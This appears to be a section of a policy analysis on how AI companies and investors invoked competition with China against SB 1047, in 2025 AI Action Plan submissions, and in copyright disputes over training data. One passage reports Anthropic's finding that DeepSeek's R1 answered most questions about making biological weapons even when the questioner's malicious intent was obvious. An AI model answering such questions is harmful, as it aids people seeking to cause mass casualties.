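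The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 were California Democrats, whose views probably counted for more with Newsom than an investor's. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in an August 7 letter to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for other people's misuse, and that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off. The letter did not mention China. Eight House Democrats from the state, including Lofgren, then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill neglected "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation" in favour of hypothetical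 ones.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) did mention China in a third letter, sent to the speaker of the state assembly on August 19. Near the end, they wrote that the United States led China in AI, that the lead was "by no means guaranteed", and that "great care must be taken to avoid damaging innovation in America". They did not estimate the size of the lead or how much SB 1047 might reduce it.

A more developed argument in the same letter has the same structure as the China argument, with other American states in China's place. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that if California restricted the release of open models, developers could release them in another state and Californians could still download them. The bill would then impose a burden without removing the danger. This is a serious objection to any rule with a limited reach, but the two representatives concluded that the federal government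 should act instead. The bill's supporters replied that it would have applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so developers could not have avoided it by moving to Texas.

Business groups rarely named China. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition that included the National Venture Capital Association, warned that SB 1047 "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI". The association's own letter, NVCA (2024), referred to "America's global leadership in AI". Two other trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), feared that the bill would direct users to "less safe foreign models". Meta's June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, focused on open source, small businesses and the lack of testing standards.

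Open models got far more attention than China, and opponents could point to a specific problem with how the bill treated them. Its duties covered copies of a model and versions that others had altered without extensive retraining. A company that releases model weights cannot supervise what people do with them, so it might have had to defend itself in court for failing to anticipate someone else's changes. Mozilla, a nonprofit with no frontier model to protect, also raised this problem. The final text reduced the legal risk but did not remove it. It required shutdown only for copies under the developer's control and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled.

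Anthropic was more favorable to the bill than OpenAI. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists it with Elon Musk among the cautious supporters. In July, Anthropic had asked for changes, including less power for the state to punish companies before any harm had occurred. After the amendments, Dario Amodei told Newsom in a letter dated August 21, the same day as OpenAI's, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Both companies were based in San Francisco and faced the same Chinese competitors. Both had already published safety policies resembling the plans that SB 1047 required, so it is hard to believe that writing such a plan would have slowed either of them much, although the legal liability would have been new.

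### Newsom's veto message

The main reason Newsom (2024) gave for his veto was that SB 1047 used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI's capabilities and risks were developing.

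Newsom did not mention China or foreign competition. He came closest when he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His complaint that the bill covered too few models was nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it would cover too many.

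Other objections match Newsom's veto message more closely. Three weeks earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had written that equating a model's size with its risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, and Lofgren had criticised the bill's lack of evidence. But the letters may only have confirmed what Newsom already thought, since the Chamber quoted his own remark at Berkeley earlier in the year that over-regulation could put the state in "a perilous position". Pressure from his own party is another plausible explanation for the veto, since Nancy Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

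The public record gives little reason to think the China argument decided Newsom's veto, though he may have heard it in private and left it out of his veto message. Andreessen thanked him on X for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism", again without mentioning China. Newsom was not opposed to AI laws in general, and he signed 17 others from the same session.

Newsom's demand for evidence also carries a risk. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly jumped. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a missed opportunity" and said it left everyone less safe.

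### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. The group, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener used the group's work in a new bill, SB 53, which his office presented as turning the industry's voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

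| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

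SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, which, along with public reporting, were the parts of the earlier bill that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which answers much of the objection about start-ups. SB 53 still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, although Newsom had criticised that kind of threshold in 2024. This suggests that how heavy SB 1047's obligations were mattered more to him than he had said.

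The timing is further evidence that fear of Chinese competition did not drive the veto. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models then publicly available. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because of that fear, R1 should have made him more reluctant to regulate, yet he later signed SB 53. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 required much less of developers.

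Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed but said it would have preferred a federal standard. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected to states taking the lead in governing a national market. These objections mostly concerned duplicate rules, the argument that later became central to the campaign to override state AI laws.

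Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated the China argument against New York's RAISE Act, though without naming China. He wrote on X that the bill would only hurt the United States while the country's adversaries were racing ahead. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state legislature passed it in June 2025. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress the AI industry later spent money to oppose.

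Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law is stricter than California's in some respects, since a new state office oversees developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for federal legislation. Midha's objection applies less to this version, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not let the state block a release.

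## Company submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and the leading American AI companies replied within about ten days of each other. Most cited competition with China, but they disagreed about what policies it required, especially on chip exports. The Plan, published in July, gave them much of what they wanted on permits, government use of AI and open-weight models. It did not override state AI laws, although OpenAI had argued that those laws gave China an advantage.

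### The call for comments

Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025) invited comments of up to 15 pages by March 15. It did not mention China, so the companies that wrote about China raised the subject themselves.

Officials wrote in the notice that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, and that Biden's order had imposed such requirements. Vice President JD Vance also told a summit in Paris in February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The administration had already promised lighter rules, so a company's general request for them is little evidence that the company influenced the plan.

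Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their words without attribution, so readers could identify any passage copied into the Plan only by comparing it with the submissions.

### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, signed its March 13 submission. Lehane (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition", and "not because of its capabilities", which he judged at best on par with those of several American models. He concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

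Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. Two had little to do with American law: an authoritarian government can quickly direct energy, data and money to AI, and its Belt and Road programme gives it leverage over countries that need infrastructure. Another, "copyright arbitrage", supported OpenAI's request for fair-use protection. The last was "regulatory arbitrage", by which Lehane meant that Chinese developers gain when American states pass AI laws, because states can enforce those laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

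Lehane was probably right about enforcement. California can fine a company based in San Francisco, but it has little power over a developer in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. Federal law has the same limit, so the argument also counts against binding federal rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Seven months later it wanted the federal scheme to be "purely voluntary". Lehane also did not estimate how much delay state laws would cause, writing only that they "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" that "may hinder" competitiveness.

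Under OpenAI's proposal, the Commerce Department would run a partnership with AI companies, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested frontier models. Companies that joined would let the government test their models on secure federal premises. In return, they would get classified information about threats, an easier route to national security contracts, and relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed so far that year. The relief would include protection from state rules on "frontier model security".

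Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. A footnote acknowledged that only Congress could override state law, so the Plan alone could not fulfill this request.

OpenAI offered little in exchange. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to similar voluntary testing under Biden. The figure of 781 also makes the problem look larger than it was, because most proposed bills never become law. ML Strategies' *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s AI Policies Under Investigation* (2025) gave a different count, reporting that by August states had introduced 260 AI bills that year and enacted 22, on subjects such as deepfakes, bias and surveillance. Few of those would have affected how OpenAI trained its models.

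The proposal's protections were for companies that joined the partnership, and the only state rules Lehane specified were those on frontier model security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore overstated the proposal in *OpenAI #11* when he called it a demand for exemption from all liability. His more general objection, that every industry would like to say that any requirement placed on it helps its foreign competitors, is stronger.

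OpenAI wanted looser chip export rules for most of the world and strict ones for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule to stop China from obtaining American chips through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 could import chips without a cap, most faced limits, and China and a few others were in the bottom tier. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but remove the caps on each country's computing power and reserve the middle tier for countries that had let chips leak to China. These changes would have opened more countries to American data centres. OpenAI also wanted the United States to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips.

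Lehane wrote that power lines can take ten years or more to complete, and that a cloud or AI service needs 12 to 18 months to pass the government's security review, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. OpenAI proposed special economic zones with faster permits and exemptions from some environmental reviews. It also proposed a temporary waiver so that agencies could try AI tools before the security review was complete, and suggested that a model's top-20 ranking on a recognised test could count towards approval, a criterion that OpenAI could expect to meet.

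These figures support the third premise better than anything Lehane wrote about state laws, because a shortage of electricity can hold back both the training and the use of models. The security review, by contrast, delays the government's use of a model but not the development of the next one.

### What the other companies asked for

Google and Anthropic published full submissions, and Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI published summaries of theirs. Meta gave its text to the technology newsletter Platformer, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the company's position on chip exports in a blog post. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised Microsoft's submission.

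| Company | Claim about China | Main requests | Rules it would be freed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R1 shows that the US lead is narrow and shrinking | Voluntary federal partnership, wider chip exports, faster permits and government purchasing | State laws on frontier model safety, country caps on chips, some environmental reviews |
| Google | The US lead is not assured, and Chinese entities are winning more US patents | One national framework for frontier models, more energy, easier challenges to patents | State laws on frontier models, parts of the diffusion rule, liability for customers' misuse |
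| Meta | Limits on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard | Support for open models, including their use in government | Possible export controls on open models, differing state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | R1 shows that rivals may catch up if the US neglects competitiveness | Federal leadership on AI models, public computing resources for start-ups | Rules on how developers build models |
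| Scale AI | The US government is behind China's in using AI | More government use, promotion of US technology abroad | None named |
| Microsoft | Chinese firms can reach advanced chips through small data centres abroad | A modern grid, more government data, wider chip exports with stronger enforcement | Chip limits for countries moved to the top tier |
| Anthropic | China is advancing, and R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Tighter chip controls, federal testing, 50 gigawatts of new power | Slow permitting |

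The companies disagreed most openly about the diffusion rule. Anthropic (2025) wanted it tightened. Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a government review. Anthropic asked the administration to lower that limit because of the risk of smuggling. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to have uncapped access. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

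Each company's position matches its business. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world, and OpenAI needs data centres and customers abroad. Microsoft also wanted better enforcement of a provision that restricted the most advanced chips to data centres the US government had certified as secure. That could have stopped Chinese companies from renting such chips from less careful operators, and it would have hurt some of Microsoft's smaller competitors.

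Anthropic wanted the government to also restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier limits. Anthropic wrote that the H20 was worse than the H100 at initial training but excelled at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. Scale AI wanted a full review of existing export controls before any new ones, along with better enforcement. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to a comparison of submissions by Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

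The dispute over chips also matters for the first premise, because if export controls can slow China, its pace depends partly on what the United States does. Anthropic wrote that controls "will slow adversarial development of powerful AI", and OpenAI also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Both companies could still believe that China will eventually develop powerful AI. But anyone who expects chip controls to give the United States more time must accept that some of that time could be used for safety.

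Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the government to first build the expertise to judge that evidence, and to preserve the AI Safety Institute. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz rejected rules on model development altogether and asked the government to enforce existing laws against harmful uses. Google did not want developers to be responsible when customers misused their models.

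Meta and Anthropic also disagreed about model weights. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta wrote that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race. Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", because a rival that obtained a frontier model's weights would gain the benefit of chips it could not buy. Platformer pointed out that Meta had not mentioned researchers who used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. Such use is a drawback of open release, but Meta could reply that the same researchers would otherwise have used a Chinese model.

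Companies agreed more about state laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the federal government to take the lead. So did Uber, which was worried about inconsistent rules for its ride-hailing service, and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Neither Uber nor JPMorgan was racing a Chinese developer to build a frontier model, so the cost of complying with many different laws was enough on its own to make some companies want preemption.

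### Whether DeepSeek was new evidence

Platformer wrote that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they already wanted. OpenAI's submission supports this. Lehane wrote that its proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint or, on copyright, updated it. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint on January 13, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Andreessen Horowitz had also made its argument about relying on existing law earlier, in its 2024 letter against SB 1047.

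R1 gave new support to an old request by providing some evidence of how good Chinese models were, which Altman had not done in his July 2024 op-ed. A safety rule that delayed American companies by three months would hardly threaten a two-year lead, but it would use up half of a six-month lead. Evidence of a narrower lead therefore makes the third premise more plausible for any rule that causes a delay. R1 was also free to download, which made it a competitor for users around the world and made Meta's argument about open models stronger than it had been a year earlier.

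Andreessen Horowitz wrote that R1 had shown that "failing to prioritize competitiveness may slow American AI development". R1 showed faster progress in China, but it did not show that American rules had slowed anyone down. When DeepSeek released the model, no binding state safety law for frontier models was in force, and Trump revoked Biden's order that same day. OpenAI did not discuss how much DeepSeek had learned from American models, though that affects whether China could have moved as fast without those models.

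Anthropic, by contrast, treated Chinese progress as a reason for more government oversight of AI. It had tested R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself dangerous enough to matter for national security, but a more capable model that answered such questions might be, and anyone could download it. Anthropic therefore wanted the government to be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American.

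OpenAI's warnings about DeepSeek conflated different risks. Lehane described the company as state-controlled and wrote that its users gave up their privacy, because Chinese law could force it to hand over their data. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek cannot take data from someone who runs the model on their own computer, or alter a copy they have downloaded. Mowshowitz is right, although DeepSeek could build hidden flaws into a model before releasing it. The privacy risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or website.

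Mowshowitz was scathing about OpenAI's tone, but he also relayed the writer John Pressman's defence of it, which was that the administration had asked how the United States could stay ahead in AI, so OpenAI naturally presented its requests as ways to beat China. This explains the language but adds no evidence for the claims. It also suggests that the companies emphasised China partly because they thought the White House wanted to hear about it.

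### Studies of the 10,068 comments

Many of the comments came from outside the large companies. The federal office that ran the consultation published 10,068 comments after removing duplicates and irrelevant replies, according to NITRD's official archive, *Comments Received in Response to*. The think tank IFP used AI to extract the policy recommendations from all of them and put them in a searchable database.

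The most detailed published analysis is *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025). They read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the full set by type of author and outlook, after discarding 485 comments with no real policy content. The six outlooks included "Accelerationist", for people who emphasise speed and deregulation, "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". To check the method, they compared Gemini's labels with those of an OpenAI model, which matched about 99 percent of the time on type of institution and about 85 percent on outlook.

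The researchers found that industry put innovation, competitiveness and federal preemption first, while civil society groups cared more about trust, accountability and civil liberties. Frontier developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be accelerationists. Older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Safety was largely absent from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic's the notable exception.

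This study cannot show how common the China argument was. The researchers' instructions to Gemini listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, so a comment that used it was more likely to get that label whatever its author wanted from the government. They also counted trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Pepsi as civil society, which may have made the gap between industry and civil society look smaller than it is. People who write to the White House about AI policy are also unlikely to be typical of Americans, although the researchers describe the comments as a representative snapshot of American opinion.

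### What the Plan adopted

The administration published the Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. The Plan states that "the AI race is America's to win", in a passage quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Trump also promised at the launch that America would win, and the next day Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Plan "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*.

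| Request | Made by | Result in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly adopted: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Voluntary federal testing of models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted, but without the liability protections OpenAI wanted |
| Required testing if the evidence justifies it | Anthropic | Ignored |
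| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Adopted |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Adopted |
| A target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Anthropic | Ignored |
| More use of AI in government | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Scale AI, Anthropic | Adopted |
| A new institute to give start-ups computing power | Andreessen Horowitz | Partly adopted: wider access to computing, but no new institute |
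| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Partly adopted: better enforcement, but nothing on the H20 |
| A review before any new export controls | Scale AI | Ignored: the Plan called for new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment |
| Fair-use protection for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Ignored |

The administration wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. ML Strategies correctly noted that the Plan did not mention preemption, but a state that regulated AI heavily could lose funding. Georgetown Law's analysis linked industry lobbying to the administration's earlier support for a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had rejected that moratorium three weeks before the Plan came out, which may explain why officials chose a weaker measure that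 did not need a vote in Congress.

In the Plan's section on removing regulation, the administration argued that red tape threatened American leadership in general, but did not mention China. It did name China when discussing electricity, contrasting stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid. The Plan therefore used the comparison with China to support building more power plants, where the companies had the best evidence of delay, rather than to argue for fewer state AI laws.

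The Plan proposed exempting more data-centre projects from full environmental review. OpenAI and CNAS had both asked for exemptions of exactly this kind, though IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, says the proposal went further than commenters had suggested. Trump had also made energy and faster permitting a priority on his first day in office, before any of the commenters wrote in.

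OpenAI's submission and the Plan match more closely on foreign models. OpenAI had asked the government to compare American AI with that of its adversaries and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The Plan gave the Commerce Department nearly the same job, including the search for backdoors. The task went to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the institute in March, and the department renamed it in June. Anthropic had also wanted the government to test foreign models, and officials worried about DeepSeek could have thought of this themselves. Still, OpenAI's request was specific and the wording is similar, so this is better evidence of influence than the Plan's general support for innovation. The measure increased government scrutiny of Chinese models but did not exempt American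 developers from any rule.

Meta's argument also appears in the Plan. The administration wrote that open models could become global standards and therefore had geostrategic value, much as Meta had warned that DeepSeek would set the standard if American companies could not. VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* reports that many people were surprised to see open models among the top priorities. Meta was not alone in wanting this, as CNAS and two other research and advocacy groups had also told the White House that the United States needed to remain at the frontier of open models. GSA (2025), the agency that manages federal purchasing, announced that the government had agreed in September to make Meta's Llama models available to all federal agencies.

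The companies had less success in shaping the diffusion rule. OpenAI had wanted to revise its three tiers and Anthropic to tighten them, but in May the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy*. This was closest to what Google wanted. The Plan called for a campaign to sell friendly countries complete packages of American AI technology instead of rationing chips among them. The Commerce Department launched a programme to do this in October, as Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reports.

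The administration also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". OpenAI had not requested this condition, which had nothing to do with the race with China.

Anthropic and Scale AI had disagreed in March, but both claimed success in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed pillars that "closely reflect" the company's own recommendations. It listed the priorities of Scale's March submission as "Promote, Unleash, and Innovate", omitting a fourth, "Protect", which had contained the company's request to review existing export controls before adding new ones.

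## Training on copyrighted works

OpenAI made its boldest claim about China in the copyright section of its Action Plan submission, where it wrote that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". The Plan did not mention copyright, but President Trump sided with the industry when he launched it, and the federal government later did the same in court. In the main American rulings so far, judges have based their decisions on grounds other than competition with China.

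### The legal question

To train a language model, a developer copies text, often whole books and articles, and runs it through the model, which learns to predict what comes next. Unless this copying counts as fair use, the developer needs the copyright owners' permission. To decide whether a use is fair, an American judge weighs its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" purpose, one that does something new with the work, favours the person who copied it. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges can also consider the public benefits of the copying. Competition with China is most likely to enter a fair-use case as an argument about those benefits.

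### OpenAI's claim

Lehane argued that China gained from "copyright arbitrage". He said Chinese developers were unlikely to respect American or European copyright and probably had all the same data already, so limits on American firms would disadvantage those firms while doing little to protect authors. OpenAI's position was that existing law already allowed training, so Lehane did not ask for a new copyright law. He wanted the government to defend fair use in international talks, check whether other countries were restricting American firms' access to data, release more of its own data, and take a position in lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk.

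Google also wanted fair use to cover AI training (Tech Edition, 2025), and it complained about long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Meta wanted the administration to declare that training on publicly available data was fair use. Andreessen Horowitz had told the Copyright Office in 2023 that liability for model developers would kill or seriously hamper their work, and that investors had committed billions of dollars on the understanding that copying for training was legal. Google's complaint fits the third premise best, because a long negotiation can delay a model, whereas a fee mainly makes it more expensive.

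### Do American firms need the data free of charge?

Lehane was probably right that Chinese developers use copyrighted works without permission. In a 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model, DeepSeek listed e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among the model's training data. But Anthropic and Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, so this does not show that Chinese firms had better data. OpenAI was warning about what would happen if American courts stopped the practice.

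The weakest step in OpenAI's argument is Lehane's contrast between Chinese developers who have "unfettered access to data" and American companies "left without fair use access", which ignores the possibility of paying. If a court rejected fair use, developers would need permission to use copyrighted works, but many owners would sell it. Chinese developers may also get cheaper electricity through state support, but that isn't a reason for American power companies to supply OpenAI for free. To show that the data has to be free, OpenAI would need to show that paying for it would slow American developers enough to make them lose their lead. It gave no estimate of the price or the delay.

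Lehane also wrote that more government data would be especially important if copyright rules restricted what companies could use. That is sensible, but it assumes the competition with China would continue under those rules. If Alexandr Wang was right that China already led on data but not on computing power or algorithms, a disadvantage in data does not decide the competition by itself.

### Could licensing supply the data?

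The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief in the OpenAI cases that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist and that courts should count the harm to those markets. OpenAI itself has signed deals with publishers including Axel Springer and News Corp.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replies that "content licensing at internet scale is impossible", and that a licence that buys access or avoids a lawsuit does not prove that a broader market exists. In a separate commentary, Sag accepts that developers can license valuable, concentrated sources such as Reddit, but says they cannot license the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a leading model needs.

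The two sides are partly talking about different data. A developer can license a large share of recent books and news by negotiating with a few dozen companies. It cannot do this for old blog posts and forum comments, where finding the owner might cost far more than the licence. Congress could address this by letting a collecting society license works on behalf of many owners, as happens with music, or by requiring payment only for works whose owners register them. The difficulty of finding owners is a good reason not to require individual permission for every web page, but it hardly justifies letting developers use a major publisher's catalogue without paying.

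### How much would authors gain?

Lehane's point about authors is correct for Chinese developers, because an American ruling would not stop a company in Hangzhou from training on American novels. But such a ruling could earn authors money from American developers, and authors would presumably rather be paid by some of the companies that use their work than by none.

American copyright owners can also sue Chinese companies that sell to Americans. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California over its video generator. The European Union's AI Act goes further. According to Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, developers selling general-purpose models in the EU should follow its copyright rules wherever they did the training, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. *Justice Department sides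 with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the EU's approach with the American government's position. A similar US rule would treat OpenAI and DeepSeek alike when they sold their services in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

More than 400 actors, directors and musicians argued in a March 2025 letter to the White House that American leadership in AI should not come at the expense of the creative industries, in which the United States also leads. This is a fair answer to the economic version of the argument, which includes the gains to one American industry but not the losses to another. It does not answer OpenAI's claim about national security.

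### Chinese rules on training data

On paper, Chinese developers also face limits on the data they can use. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer these services to the public to use data from lawful sources and respect other people's intellectual property.

Chinese courts have applied copyright law to AI companies in at least two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to stop its service from generating images of the character and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court did not order it to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform partly responsible after users trained and shared add-on models that produced Ultraman images. But they suggested that training could be lawful if it was not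 meant to reproduce the original work and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

Neither case settled whether a developer may train a large model on copyrighted books, so Chinese law on the main question was about as uncertain as American law. But the amounts at stake were much smaller in China, and a government that wants its AI companies to succeed might not enforce the rules strictly. Lehane's prediction about how Chinese companies would behave is therefore easier to defend than his claim that their access is unfettered.

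### The California rulings and Anthropic's settlement

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so" and ruled that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he rejected the fair use defense for the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library, and left that part of the case for trial.

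Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought that AI models could flood the market with competing books, and that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them. His reasoning applies equally well to OpenAI's claim that the race with China would be over, although he was not writing about China.

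Neither judge relied on competition with China. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate a few weeks later, wanted courts and legislators to consider it. He urged caution because both the United States and China had made AI a national priority. Lee also noted that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the models produced infringing copies of their books, so a case with such evidence could end differently.

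Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The company had raised $13 billion from investors in September 2025, the month the parties made the terms public, and it has remained a leading developer, so the payment does not seem to have threatened its position. However, the settlement covered only past conduct, and paying for everything a developer uses could cost much more. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At $3,000 each, those would cost about $32 billion. This almost certainly overstates licence fees, because the Anthropic figure reflects the penalties for piracy and a news article is usually worth less than a book.

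### The federal government's position

The US Copyright Office released an early version of its report on AI training in May 2025. The office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said a developer would probably go beyond fair use by making commercial use of large collections of copyrighted works to produce competing material, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. The office preferred to let the licensing market develop without government intervention, and argued that the best way to maintain American leadership was to support both the AI and creative industries. Trump fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the release, and she challenged her removal in court.

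At the launch of the Action Plan in July, Trump said that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article or book it learned from, and that China was not doing so. This was very close to OpenAI's argument. In March 2026 the White House said in a list of legislative recommendations that training on copyrighted material did not violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, but without deciding when developers would need a licence.

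The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1 in the OpenAI cases, argued that training on text is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes it as apparently the first direct federal intervention in a copyright case about AI training. The department disagreed with Chhabria's theory of market harm and wrote that the Copyright Office's similar view deserved no deference.

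In the filing, the department warns that restrictive rules would help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered", but does not name China. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's survival. It claims only that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage to competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. This claim is more cautious and more plausible than OpenAI's prediction.

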